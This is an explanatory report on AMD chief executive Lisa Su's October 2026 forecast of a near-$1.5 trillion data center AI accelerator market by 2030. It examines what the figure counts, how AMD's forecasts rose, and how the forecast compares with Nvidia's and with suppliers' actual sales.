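# Lisa Su's forecast of a $1.5 trillion market for data center AI accelerators by 2030: what it says and how to judge it

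## What Lisa Su forecast in October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Lisa Su, chair and chief executive of the American chip company Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), forecast that the world market for data center AI accelerators would come close to $1.5 trillion by 2030. A data center AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. Su gave the figure in the opening keynote of the OCP Global Summit, a yearly conference on data center hardware. She added that inference, which means running finished models, makes up about 60% of the market, and that sales of server CPUs, the general-purpose processors in data centers, would pass $200 billion. The $1.5 trillion is spending in 2030 alone, by all buyers, on chips from all suppliers, of which AMD is a fairly small one.

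### AMD, its rivals and the Open Compute Project

AMD designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. Its data center business sells the EPYC family of server CPUs and the Instinct family of graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they suit AI because they carry out many simple calculations at once. The data center business took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 107% more than a year earlier and 58% of the company's revenue, according to 金融界 (Jinrongjie, 2026), in *年内暴涨182%！AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”*.

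AMD is much stronger in server CPUs than in accelerators. Its old rival in server CPUs is Intel, and in slides from July 2026 AMD put its share of revenue in that market at 46%. In accelerators it trails Nvidia. Semafor's *AMD CEO sees chip market reaching $1 trillion by 2030* (2025) noted that Nvidia had a head start in GPUs and holds a massive market share. AMD's main attempt to catch up is Helios, a rack-scale system, meaning a cabinet of accelerators, CPUs and network chips that customers buy and run as one machine. Fortune (2026) described it as a direct competitor to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems.

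A third group of suppliers makes custom accelerators, which are AI chips designed for one company's needs. Google's TPU is the best-known example, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. These companies also buy GPUs in large numbers, so they are customers of Nvidia and AMD as well as rivals. Su sees a place for such chips. *AMD Helion brings agentic AI compute at rack scale* (Gibson, 2026) quotes her as saying that data centers will need "a mix of CPUs, GPUs, purpose-built ASICs" (ASICs are chips with one specific use). But AMD expects GPUs to remain the vast majority of the accelerator market, according to Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026*.

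The Open Compute Project (OCP), which runs the summit, is an industry organization that Facebook started in 2011. Its members publish designs for servers, racks and power equipment so that different manufacturers, including competitors, can build compatible machines. AMD's Helios fits a double-width open rack format that Meta created, while Nvidia's NVL72 systems use the narrower OCP standard, as Killian (2026) explained in *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*. AMD also helps run the project. Converge Digest reported that Robert Hormuth, an AMD vice-president, was on the OCP board by the time of the 2025 summit. A market forecast made at the summit reaches people who choose and build data center equipment, and it is partly a sales argument.

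### The terms of the forecast

An accelerator does the arithmetic of an AI model. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and producing each piece of an answer requires multiplications with many of them. The accelerator performs thousands of these multiplications at once. A CPU handles more varied work, such as opening a file, searching a database or deciding where to send the next request. Helios contains both, and Killian counted eighteen blades with four GPUs and one CPU each, for a total of 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs.

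Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. A company might train a new model by running tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks on a huge collection of text. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for example to answer a tenant who pastes in a lease and asks what the notice period is. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model, so demand for inference rises and falls with use.

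People usually measure that use in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads or writes. A short common word is often one token, while a model may split "unhappiness" into two or three. According to Converge Digest, AMD estimates that the world now consumes more than 35 quadrillion tokens a month, which is over four million per person.

Su expects much of the growth to come from agentic workloads, tasks in which a model works through many steps with little human input. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a program. The model reads the code, drafts a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps ten or twenty times. Each round requires more inference on accelerators, and the tests run on CPUs. Su said in July 2026 that agents need many GPUs for inference and many CPUs to direct each step, according to 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology), in *苏姿丰坚定“看多”AI算力*.

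Total addressable market (TAM) is a seller's estimate of all yearly spending on a class of product, whoever supplies it. If the people of a town spend $10 million a year on bread, a new bakery has a TAM of $10 million, even if it sells only $50,000 of bread in its first year. Compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is the constant yearly growth rate that would take a starting value to an end value. At a CAGR of 50%, a market of $100 million grows to $150 million after one year, $225 million after two and about $760 million after five.

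### The keynote, claim by claim

AMD introduced the Helion rack for agentic work at the summit in San Jose on 12 October (Schroth, 2026, *AMD's Helion Rack Packs 32,768 Zen 6 Cores*), and most English-language coverage focused on the rack. The market figures come chiefly from the Chinese financial press. English readers therefore get Su's remarks on market size as translations back from Chinese, so small differences in wording deserve some care.

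The Chinese accounts agree on the accelerator forecast. 财联社 (Cailianshe, 2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”，CPU市场需求将爆发式增长*, reported that AMD expects the market to be close to $1.5 trillion in 2030. Zhang (张), in *苏姿丰将2026年称为“推理之年”，AMD预测2030年CPU市场空间翻倍至2000亿美元*, used the same expression for "close to", and Jinrongjie used a near synonym. All three paraphrased Su here instead of quoting her. A figure of $1.45 trillion would fit "close to", and it would be only slightly above the $1.4 trillion AMD had forecast in July.

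The accounts differ on whether Su's 60% figure for inference describes the present or the future. Cailianshe quoted her as saying that inference will "in future" make up 60% of the whole market. Zhang quoted her as saying that the share is about 60% "now", although Zhang's own summary, a line earlier, also placed it in the future. An English quotation from July favors "now". In *AMD Highlights Solutions for Agentic AI at Conference*, Jander (2026) quoted Su as saying that "roughly 60 percent of the global AI compute capacity" would serve inference in 2026. It would therefore be rash to treat 60% of $1.5 trillion as Su's forecast of inference spending in 2030, because she may have meant a share of computing capacity in 2026.

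Su said more about CPUs, and here both Cailianshe and Zhang quoted her directly. She said that AMD had raised its estimate of this market three times in nine months, and that it expected the market to grow about 50% a year over the next four to five years and exceed $200 billion by 2030. Her forecast is consistent with quite different starting sizes for the market, because growth of 50% a year multiplies a market by about five in four years and by about seven and a half in five.

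Her other claims were about AMD's own business. She said that volume shipments of Helios had begun in September, with the first systems going to Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Anthropic, and that production would keep rising through the first half of 2027. Jinrongjie also reported that AMD plans a large increase in chip supply in 2027, needs more advanced manufacturing capacity, and is planning its supply three to five years ahead. Unlike the market figures, these claims can be checked within months against AMD's later financial results and what its customers report.

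### A vendor's estimate of everyone's sales

Listed companies often publish guidance, a forecast of their own revenue or profit for the coming quarter or year. Investors compare it with the results and tend to sell the shares if the company falls short. They can't test a TAM forecast this way, because it covers the sales of every seller, including Nvidia and Google's suppliers as well as AMD, no auditor certifies the total, and the sellers can change what counts as part of the market before 2030.

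AMD's phrasing can blur the difference between the size of the market and AMD's sales. Its July press release, *AAI 2026* (2026), put "AMD's TAM" at about $2 trillion in 2030, a wider total that includes chips for personal computers and other devices. The phrase means the market AMD could sell into, and Su said in July that no one company could serve all of it, according to GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*. A reprint of a November 2025 Reuters story carried the headline *Lisa Su Expects AMD Chip Sales to Hit $1 Trillion* (Reuters, 2025), although the $1 trillion was AMD's estimate at the time for the whole market. The story's first sentence said AMD expected its own data center chip revenue to reach $100 billion a year within five years.

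At its second-quarter 2026 rate, AMD's data center business would bring in about $27 billion a year, including CPU sales, which is less than 2% of $1.5 trillion. AMD could reach its $100 billion target even if the market were only half the size Su forecast, or miss it in a market that grew exactly as she expected if the growth went to Nvidia and custom chips.

A forecast like this is legally a "forward-looking" statement. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields American listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they identify them as forecasts and attach meaningful warnings. The warning in AMD's July slides covers "AMD's total addressable markets", among other matters. It refers to risks "difficult to predict and generally beyond AMD's control", and AMD disclaims any duty to update its forecasts except where the law requires it.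 Such warnings are routine, and AMD attached a similar one to a 2025 press release about Helios. The warning is therefore not a sign that AMD doubts its figure, though it does mean that the company has not promised the market will reach it.

Su has been fairly open about the forecast's uncertainty. In July, she was asked why AMD still expected fast growth when companies were starting to limit their spending on tokens. According to Tencent Technology's Chinese account, she answered that predicting markets is perhaps among the hardest things and that the forecast would probably not be exactly right. But she had no doubt that the market would grow. "No matter what, it's up and to the right," she told reporters, as quoted in GamesBeat's *Why AMD CEO Lisa Su is so confident about the AI boom*.

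There are still two reasons to take the estimate seriously. Large customers have to plan chips, power and buildings years in advance, and Su says AMD works with them on those plans more closely than ever. Few outsiders know as much about what the biggest buyers intend. AMD must also reserve manufacturing capacity long before it sells the chips, so overestimating demand could be costly. This second reason is limited, though, because AMD reserves capacity for its own expected sales, not for the whole market.

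AMD also has incentives to forecast a large market. Such a forecast supports its share price, encourages suppliers to expand, and reassures customers that AMD will keep investing in the next generation of chips. The share price had risen 182% in 2026 by the time of the summit, according to the headline in Jinrongjie. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also made a large forecast, of $3 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030, though for the broader category of AI infrastructure, according to Business Day's *AMD expects data centre market to reach $1-trillion by 2030* (2025). TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* predicts that AMD will win share from Nvidia through 2030, yet treats AMD's July estimate of the accelerator market, which was if anything lower than the October figure, as a best-case scenario.

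### Questions for judging the forecast

Whether the forecast deserves belief depends on evidence of several kinds, and a reader can take the questions in this order:

1. What does AMD count in the $1.5 trillion, and do other forecasters who count the same things arrive at a similar sum?
2. How did AMD's earlier figures rise to this one, and how fast would sales have to grow from their present level to reach it?
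3. What is the 60% for inference a share of, in which year, and does the use of AI models bear it out?
4. Can agentic workloads lift the server CPU market above $200 billion?
5. Can manufacturers supply enough chips and memory, and can data centers get enough electricity to run them?
6. Can the hyperscalers (the companies that run very large data centers) and the AI developers afford purchases on this scale, year after year?
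7. How much have AMD's customers actually ordered and received, and what share of the market does that give the company?

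## What the $1.5 trillion counts, and how it compares with other forecasts

The $1.5 trillion probably covers spending on chips, but not on the racks, cables, buildings and power equipment around them. The accounts of Su's October speech don't include a definition, so the best evidence of what the figure covers is what AMD said about its earlier forecasts.

### Chips and not data centers

AMD gave its fullest explanation of what it counts in December 2025, in a discussion with investors transcribed in *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference* (2025). The moderator asked why Nvidia spoke of a market of $3 trillion to $4 trillion when AMD spoke of $1 trillion. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, answered that AMD was estimating the market for "silicon", meaning chips. She included GPUs, custom accelerators, CPUs and some networking chips, but left out racks, cables and data center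 construction. Her colleague Matt Ramsay added that a forecast of all data center spending would include "power and buildings and water and cement", which AMD will never sell.

Hu was describing a total for all data center chips that AMD had published a month earlier. The October 2026 forecast is for accelerators only, and AMD has not publicly restated what that forecast counts. In its July 2026 slides, which forecast $1.4 trillion, AMD labeled the category "Data Center AI Accelerator TAM". Su called it the "AI accelerator market" in her July keynote, according to the transcript *Advancing AI 2026* (2026). But S&P Global (2026) described the same $1.4 trillion as an "AI accelerator and system market", which would cover more than chips. The chips-only reading has better support because it matches AMD's own wording and its finance chief's explanation.

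It also fits the way AMD sells Helios. AMD presents Helios as a complete rack, but Ramsay told the Barclays audience that "we are not selling racks. We are not selling servers." Manufacturers such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro sell the finished systems. AMD sells them the chips, licenses its reference design and helps arrange the supply of other parts. AMD's revenue doesn't include what customers pay for the cabinet, cables and power supplies, and Hu left that spending out of AMD's market estimate too.

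### Memory and networking

A forecast of accelerator sales almost certainly includes memory as well as processors. Su said in the July keynote that AMD's MI455X GPU combines 12 pieces of silicon with 432 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that sits in the same package. A customer can't buy the GPU without this memory. The module that goes into Helios also carries power circuits and metal plates for liquid cooling. If AMD counts the price of the whole module, its "silicon" market also includes a little non-silicon hardware.

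Ordinary server memory would fall outside the forecast under Hu's definition. According to Semicon Alpha, a newsletter that summarized remarks by Hu and Ramsay, server manufacturers and hyperscalers buy most of it themselves, and it doesn't pass through AMD's accounts.

Accelerators contain memory, so the market can grow in dollars just because memory gets more expensive. Suppose an accelerator sells for $40,000, including $10,000 for memory. If the price of memory doubles and the seller passes on the full increase, a million accelerators bring in $50 billion instead of $40 billion, with no extra computing power. This matters in 2026 because memory costs are rising. Semicon Alpha reported that Hu acknowledged unprecedented inflation in memory costs and planned to share the increases with customers. Morgan (2026) wrote in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps* that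 prices of CPUs, GPUs, memory and networking chips were all rising because demand exceeded supply. AMD has not published the number of accelerators or the average price behind its forecast, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth comes from more chips and how much from higher prices.

It is less clear how much networking the figure includes. "Scale-up" links join the accelerators inside a rack so that they work as one machine. "Scale-out" links connect racks, and "scale-across" links connect separate data centers. When Hu listed what AMD counted in 2025, the only networking she mentioned was scale-up. The Next Platform (2025) noted that Nvidia's market was a little larger than AMD's because Nvidia also sells scale-out and scale-across networking. But AMD makes scale-out network cards for Helios, so it could reasonably count those too. The label on the July chart suggests that AMD now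 leaves all networking out of the accelerator figure, though the company has not said so. Dividing Nvidia's data center revenue by the accelerator market will overstate Nvidia's share unless its networking sales are subtracted first.

### Chips that companies build for themselves

AMD's forecast includes custom accelerators. Hu said in December 2025 that they would make up 20% to 25% of the market, and Ramsay put general-purpose GPUs at 75% to 80%. In July 2026 Su said only that GPUs would be the "vast majority". If the December shares still hold, the $1.5 trillion would be roughly $300 billion to $375 billion of custom accelerators and $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion of GPUs.

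Google's TPU seems to belong in the custom part, because Hu discussed it in the same answer. But Ramsay also said that AMD had counted only what it could address with products it offers or could offer. Including TPUs seems inconsistent with that, because AMD doesn't sell them. AMD could argue that Google might have bought GPUs instead, or that AMD could adapt its own designs for such a customer. Ramsay described one adaptation, a version of the MI450 GPU in which AMD replaced the main computing part with one better suited to scientific work. So the market is "addressable" in the sense that AMD might compete for the order, even if the customer has already decided to design its own chip.

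An in-house chip is harder to price because no sale takes place when, for example, Google uses its own TPU. A forecaster could count what the company pays its suppliers to develop and manufacture the chip, or what it would have paid for a GPU that does the same work. If a custom accelerator costs its owner $10,000 and replaces a $30,000 GPU, a million of them add $10 billion to the market by the first method and $30 billion by the second. AMD has not disclosed which method it uses.

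Even if AMD valued custom accelerators at twice what their owners will pay, actual spending would be $150 billion to $190 billion below the forecast, and the market would still exceed $1.3 trillion.

AMD has disclosed little else about its method. In its slides for investors, it attributed the November 2025 forecast to "AMD Internal Projections" (AMD, 2025). Its July 2026 slides end with pages of endnotes on benchmark tests and its share of CPU sales, but none gives a source or method for the market figures. AMD also doesn't say there whether the figures include accelerators that Chinese companies make for Chinese buyers, or whether it adjusted the 2030 amounts for inflation.

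### From $1.4 trillion to $2 trillion

In July, AMD published three figures for 2030, the largest of which includes the other two. The table shows them with AMD's figures for 2025. The row for everything else is the total minus accelerators and CPUs.

| Market | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Data center AI accelerators | about $200 billion | about $1.4 trillion |
| Data center CPUs | about $26 billion | about $220 billion |
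| Everything else | about $139 billion | about $380 billion |
| All AMD computing markets | $365 billion | about $2 trillion |

"Everything else" includes embedded chips, which go into machines such as robots, cars and factory equipment, as well as the PC chips. Some coverage makes it sound as if the whole $2 trillion were for AI. CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings*, for example, described the $2 trillion as the market for "high-performance AI computing", while Su's phrase in July was the market for AMD's "high-performance and adaptive computing products". (Adaptive chips are ones whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after buying them.)

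The remainder would have to grow about 22% a year to get from $139 billion to $380 billion. That is fast for a group of products that includes PC processors, many of which go into machines that people replace only every few years. Either AMD expects AI to greatly increase spending on these chips, or the remainder also includes some data center products, such as networking. Rounding could also explain part of the fast growth. Su said the total was "approaching" $2 trillion, and if she meant $1.9 trillion, the remainder would be $280 billion and would grow about 15% a year.

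Su also said in July that the accelerator market would approach the size of today's entire semiconductor market. The comparison conveys the forecast's scale, but it is loose because a semiconductor total that adds up every chip company's revenue counts high-bandwidth memory twice, first when its maker sells it to AMD and again when AMD sells the accelerator containing it.

### Why the $1 trillion of November 2025 is a different total

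In November 2025 AMD forecast a data center market of more than $1 trillion in 2030, but that figure included CPUs and networking as well as accelerators, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share* (2025). The $1.5 trillion forecast of October 2026 covers only accelerators, so comparing the two doesn't show that AMD raised its forecast by half. The same article warned against comparing the $1 trillion directly with AMD's earlier forecast of $500 billion, which covered accelerators alone and was for 2028.

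A fairer comparison excludes CPUs. Su said in July 2026 that AMD had previously expected the server CPU market to reach about $60 billion. If the November total was $1 trillion, accelerators made up at most $940 billion of it, and probably less, because the total also included networking. The accelerator forecast has therefore risen by about 60% or more. The increase is similar if CPUs are included. Without networking, accelerators and CPUs together now come to about $1.7 trillion, up from less than $1 trillion in November.

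AMD also raised its starting figure for 2025 without explaining why. In November it put the whole data center market that year at about $200 billion. By July it put accelerators alone at about $200 billion, and CPUs at another $26 billion. Sales late in 2025 may have beaten AMD's expectations, or the difference may be partly rounding. AMD could also have widened its definition of an accelerator, for instance by counting more of the hardware around the chip.

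If the definition did change, part of the increase in the forecast comes from the new definition and not from growth. Removing $26 billion of CPUs from November's $200 billion leaves $174 billion, and the July figure for 2025 is about 15% higher than that. A definition that adds 15% would account for roughly $180 billion of the $1.4 trillion forecast for 2030, so most of the rise since November would remain.

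### Forecasts from Nvidia and the banks

Nvidia's forecast of $3 trillion to $4 trillion for AI infrastructure is the best-known alternative. Nvidia made it in August 2025, according to CRN Asia, 14 months before Su made hers, and AMD changed its own forecast for 2030 a great deal in that time.

Broadcom works with Google on the TPU, so its business corresponds most closely to the custom chip part of AMD's forecast. That part comes to $300 billion to $375 billion, based on the 20% to 25% share AMD gave in December. A forecast of Broadcom's own opportunity could therefore be far below $1.5 trillion without contradicting Su's forecast.

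Figures from UBS and Barclays allow only a partial comparison. UBS forecast a server CPU market of $170 billion by 2030, according to Wccftech's *AMD's Lisa Su Pushes Back on GPU Cannibalization Fears*. AMD's own CPU estimate was $120 billion at the time, but by July it was well above UBS's. At the Barclays conference, the moderator said the bank had added up more than $3 trillion of announced AI spending. That total is a tally of plans, not a forecast for one year, and he immediately asked whether companies could deploy it all on schedule.

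| Forecaster and date | What the figure covers | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, October 2026 | Data center AI accelerators | close to $1.5 trillion | 2030 |
| AMD, July 2026 (AMD) | Data center AI accelerators | about $1.4 trillion | 2030 |
| AMD, July 2026 (AMD) | Data center CPUs | about $220 billion | 2030 |
| AMD, July 2026 (AMD) | All AMD computing markets, including PCs | about $2 trillion | 2030 |
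| AMD, November 2025 (AMD) | Data center accelerators, CPUs and some networking | over $1 trillion | 2030 |
| Nvidia, August 2025 (CRN Asia) | AI infrastructure | $3 trillion to $4 trillion | by the end of the decade |
| UBS, before July 2026 (Wccftech) | Server CPUs | $170 billion | 2030 |
| Barclays, December 2025 (AMD) | Announced AI spending of all kinds | over $3 trillion | no single year |

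None of the outside figures covers accelerators alone, so none directly confirms or contradicts the $1.5 trillion. TBR did assess the accelerator market when it described AMD's July estimate as a best-case scenario, but that description isn't an alternative figure. Nvidia's forecast can still serve as a rough check if one first estimates accelerators' share of AI infrastructure spending.

### Dividing a data center dollar

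Suppose a company building an AI data center divides each dollar it spends as follows. The shares are round numbers assumed to show the method, and real projects will differ.

| Part of the data center | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Land and building | 10 |
| Power and cooling equipment | 20 |
| Network | 10 |
| CPUs | 5 |
| Accelerators | 40 |
| Ordinary memory, storage, racks and cables | 15 |

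AMD would count 40 cents of this dollar in its accelerator market and 5 cents in its CPU market. An infrastructure forecast like Nvidia's would presumably count the whole dollar. If accelerators account for 40 cents of every dollar, $1.5 trillion of accelerators implies $3.75 trillion of total spending, which is within Nvidia's range of $3 trillion to $4 trillion. That range implies $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion of accelerators.

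The result depends heavily on the accelerator share. If accelerators take 30 cents of each dollar of infrastructure spending, AMD's forecast would require $5 trillion of that spending in 2030, well above Nvidia's range. At 50 cents, it would require $3 trillion. The two forecasts agree only if the share is between 37.5 and 50 cents.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on Hu's explanation that AMD's figure was so much lower than Nvidia's in 2025 because of a difference in scope. If scope were the whole reason, all the chips AMD counted, including CPUs and some networking, would take only 25 to 33 cents of each dollar. In the example, accelerators and CPUs alone take 45 cents. If the example is close to reality, AMD also expected less growth than Nvidia in 2025, and its later increases brought its forecast roughly into line with Nvidia's. That makes the October forecast look less extreme, though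 both companies sell accelerators and gain when customers expect a large market.

The comparison also assumes that Nvidia meant spending in a single year. CRN Asia's wording, that the market would "reach" the amount, supports this. If Nvidia meant a total over several years, its forecast for 2030 alone would be much lower, making AMD's far more aggressive by comparison.

Replacement purchases would also lower the total, because a company that puts new accelerators into an existing data center doesn't have to pay for the building again and may be able to keep most of the power equipment. If a third of the accelerators bought in 2030 went into existing sites and saved those 30 cents, the total bill in the example would fall from $3.75 trillion to about $3.4 trillion, which is still more than twice the forecast for accelerators alone.

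## How AMD's forecasts rose, and the growth they now require

At the OCP summit of October 2025, AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, forecast that the accelerator market would grow from $45 billion in 2023 to $500 billion in 2028, according to Converge Digest (2025). At the next summit, Su forecast three times as much, $1.5 trillion, for 2030. Two extra years of growth account for most of the difference. Much of the rest comes from growth through the end of 2025, which was far faster than AMD had expected. For the years after 2025, AMD now forecasts slower yearly growth than it did before.

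### Seven forecasts since 2023

Su made her first two forecasts in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. They are commonly reported as $150 billion by 2027, made in June, and $400 billion by 2027, made in December. In October 2024, she forecast $500 billion by 2028. CRN Asia dated that forecast to June 2025, but in AMD's transcript of that month's event (2025), Su said she had made it the year before. She also recalled that some analysts had asked whether she really thought the market could be that big.

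In June 2025 Su said the market would exceed $500 billion in 2028 but gave no new figure, and Papermaster still used the old figure in a speech four months later. Within weeks, AMD (2025) issued a press release about a "$1 Trillion Compute Market", a wider total that includes CPUs and some networking. AMD's $1.4 trillion forecast for accelerators came in July 2026.

| Date | Starting point | End point | Growth a year | Main reason given |
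|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | about $30 billion in 2023 | over $150 billion in 2027 | over 50% | generative AI |
| December 2023 | $45 billion in 2023 | over $400 billion in 2027 | over 70% | faster adoption of generative AI |
| October 2024 | $45 billion in 2023 | $500 billion in 2028 | over 60% | the demand AMD was seeing |
| June 2025 | no new figure | over $500 billion in 2028 | no new figure | inference growing over 80% a year |
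| November 2025 (wider total) | about $200 billion in 2025 | over $1 trillion in 2030 | about 38%, calculated | faster AI spending |
| July 2026 | about $200 billion in 2025 | about $1.4 trillion in 2030 | over 45% | AI agents |
| October 2026 | about $200 billion in 2025, from July | close to $1.5 trillion in 2030 | about 50%, calculated | inference and AI agents |

Su's explanation has changed as the forecasts have risen. In June 2025 she stressed "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer, and new uses of AI. By July 2026 she was saying that the move to agents was speeding up the accelerator market, according to Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* (2026). AMD hasn't published a calculation of how much each of these trends adds to the market in dollars.

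AMD has also raised its estimates of the market's current size. Between June and December 2023, it increased its figure for that year from about $30 billion to $45 billion, and it later increased its figure for 2025 as well. A higher starting point raises the forecast for every later year, even if the expected growth rate stays the same.

Only three steps in the table keep the same product and end year: the jump from $150 billion to $400 billion in 2023, the move to "over" $500 billion in June 2025, and the last step, from $1.4 trillion to close to $1.5 trillion. The rest combine a change of opinion with a change of date or scope. Futurum Group, for example, put the $500 billion for 2028 directly beside the $1.4 trillion for 2030. The second figure is 180% higher, but it also includes two more years of growth.

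### Was the step to $1.5 trillion a revision?

The last increase probably came from rounding, though AMD may have raised its estimate a little. An unchanged internal figure of about $1.45 trillion would fit Su's wording in both July and October.

Her CPU forecast in the same speech supports this reading. In October she said the CPU market would exceed $200 billion. This was a looser version of July's $220 billion, not a cut, and she again gave a figure of about $220 billion on the 3 November earnings call, according to an abridged Chinese translation in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026). 财联社 reports that in October she mentioned repeated increases only for the CPU forecast. If she had just added $100 billion to her main forecast, she would have had good reason to say so.

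The growth rate on AMD's July slides, "over 45%" a year, is consistent with a market of either $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion. Starting from $200 billion, reaching $1.4 trillion in five years takes growth of 47.6% a year, and reaching $1.5 trillion takes 49.6%. Growth of exactly 45% would produce a market of $1.28 trillion.

AMD's other public statements that autumn don't help much. SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion* (2026) reported that AMD raised its estimate of the AI chip market to $2 trillion at a Citi investor conference in September. But AMD had already published that figure in July, and it covered all of AMD's computing markets, not only AI chips. The article also presented the $220 billion figure for CPUs as new, though it too dated from July, so the article is poor evidence of any change in September. In 东方财富网's translation, Su's remarks about the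 data center AI business on the November call include no market figure for accelerators.

Some evidence points to a real increase. In November Su said that AMD's data center AI revenue would grow faster in 2027 than the company had predicted 90 days earlier, because customers had expanded their plans and AMD had secured more supply. Being more confident about its own sales, AMD might well have raised its market forecast slightly too. Even so, the increase is at most about $100 billion, or 7%, which is small compared with AMD's earlier changes.

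### The effect of a later end year

A forecast for 2030 will normally be higher than one for 2028 even if the forecaster has learned nothing new, so a fair comparison requires extending the older forecast to 2030. In October 2024, AMD forecast that the market would grow about 60% a year to $500 billion in 2028. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1.28 trillion in 2030 ($500 billion × 1.6 × 1.6). Su's $1.5 trillion is only about 17% higher.

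The exact annual growth rate from $45 billion in 2023 to $500 billion in 2028 is 61.9%. At that rate, the old forecast reaches $1.31 trillion in 2030, and the increase from there to the new forecast of $1.5 trillion shrinks to about 15%.

This method probably overstates what the old forecast implied for 2030, because AMD gave no growth rate for 2029 and 2030, and growth usually slows as a market gets larger. If AMD expected 40% growth a year after 2028, its old forecast implied a $980 billion market in 2030, and the new figure is 53% higher. If it expected 30% a year, the old forecast implied $845 billion, and the new figure is 78% higher.

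AMD's 2024 forecast went only as far as 2028, when it put the market at $500 billion. If the market grows at a steady rate from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.5 trillion in 2030, it will reach about $670 billion in 2028, 34% more than the earlier forecast. The gap is larger for 2025 in percentage terms. The 2024 forecast implied a market of about $118 billion that year, and AMD now puts it at about $200 billion, or 70% more.

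The newer forecast starts far above the older one but grows more slowly, by just under 50% a year instead of about 60%. If AMD had applied the 60% rate to the $200 billion of 2025, it would now be forecasting about $2.1 trillion for 2030. AMD now predicts a larger market but slower growth, which is what one would expect from a forecaster who takes account of a boom without assuming that it will continue at full speed.

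By the same comparison, the $500 billion forecast that analysts found too high in 2024 may have been more cautious than the $400 billion forecast of December 2023. The larger figure was for 2028, a year later than the smaller one. With steady growth, it implied a market of about $309 billion in 2027, nearly a quarter less than the $400 billion AMD had forecast for that year. AMD could have stood by both figures only if it expected growth to fall to 25% in 2028.

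### The path from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion

AMD's July chart gives amounts only for 2025 and 2030, so the years between must be calculated. The market must grow 7.5-fold in five years, which at a constant rate is about 49.6% a year (the fifth root of 7.5 is about 1.496). The table shows this path in billions of dollars, next to the 2024 forecast extended at its own rate, the July 2026 forecast, and a hypothetical path on which growth slows from 80% in 2026 to 65%, 50%, 35% and then 25% in 2030.

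| Year | 2024 forecast, extended | July 2026 forecast | October 2026 forecast | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 118 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2026 | 191 | 295 | 299 | 360 |
| 2027 | 309 | 436 | 448 | 594 |
| 2028 | 500 | 643 | 670 | 891 |
| 2029 | 809 | 949 | 1,003 | 1,203 |
| 2030 | 1,310 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,504 |
| Total, 2026 to 2030 | 3,119 | 3,722 | 3,920 | 4,551 |

On the steady path, buyers spend about $3.9 trillion on accelerators over five years, almost two-thirds of it in 2029 and 2030. The market has to grow by $99 billion in 2026 and by $497 billion in 2030, which is about two and a half times the entire 2025 market.

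Booms tend to develop more like the slowing path than the steady one, which is only a convenient assumption. The slowing path ends at almost the same figure but requires about $630 billion more spending along the way, because the large purchases start earlier. Readers therefore can't work out buyers' total spending from a forecast for 2030 alone. If the market runs ahead of the steady path in 2026 and 2027, buyers' finances will be under more strain before 2030.

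The required growth also depends on accelerator sales in 2025. If they were $174 billion, which is AMD's November total for that year minus CPUs, the market would have to grow 53.9% a year to reach $1.5 trillion by 2030, compared with 45.5% a year if they were $230 billion.

### Checking the figures for 2025 and 2026 against sales

Suppliers' sales provide a rough check on AMD's $200 billion figure for 2025, and Nvidia's matter most. Nvidia's fiscal year 2026 ran from late January 2025 to late January 2026, so it almost matches calendar 2025. Its data center revenue that year was about $194 billion, of which about $31 billion came from networking. That leaves a little over $160 billion for accelerators, including some CPUs and other hardware that Nvidia sells with them. Counting January 2025, when sales were lower, instead of January 2026 would reduce that total by perhaps $6 billion.

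Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI revenue, from both custom accelerators and networking chips, for its fiscal year 2025, which ended in early November. If two-thirds to three-quarters of that came from accelerators, and sales rose in the last two months of the calendar year, $15 billion is a fair estimate of its accelerator revenue for calendar 2025.

AMD doesn't publish its accelerator revenue separately. Its data center business took in roughly $17 billion in 2025, and Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported that accelerators would not overtake CPUs in that business until the last quarter of 2026. Accelerators therefore probably brought in less than half of the 2025 total, or under $8.5 billion.

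| Supplier | Estimated accelerator sales in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | about $155 billion |
| Broadcom | about $15 billion |
| AMD | about $7 billion |
| Everyone else, if AMD's total is right | about $23 billion |

The last row would have to cover Marvell and other designers of custom chips, Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and smaller companies. Together they could plausibly account for $23 billion, though that is on the high side if AMD counts custom chips only at what their owners pay suppliers. A total of $174 billion would be too low, because the three named companies alone come to about $177 billion. This suggests that AMD's higher base in July 2026 reflected strong sales at the end of 2025 more than a wider definition. In November 2025, AMD couldn't yet know how well Nvidia's quarter to January would go.

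The step to $299 billion in 2026 also looks modest compared with that quarter. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $62 billion, up about a fifth from the quarter before, and roughly $51 billion of it came from products other than networking. Four quarters at that level would total about $204 billion. If Nvidia's accelerator sales then grew by 10% a quarter, about half that quarter's growth rate, they would reach about $260 billion over the following year. The other suppliers would need to sell only about $40 billion, slightly less than the table gives for them in 2025.

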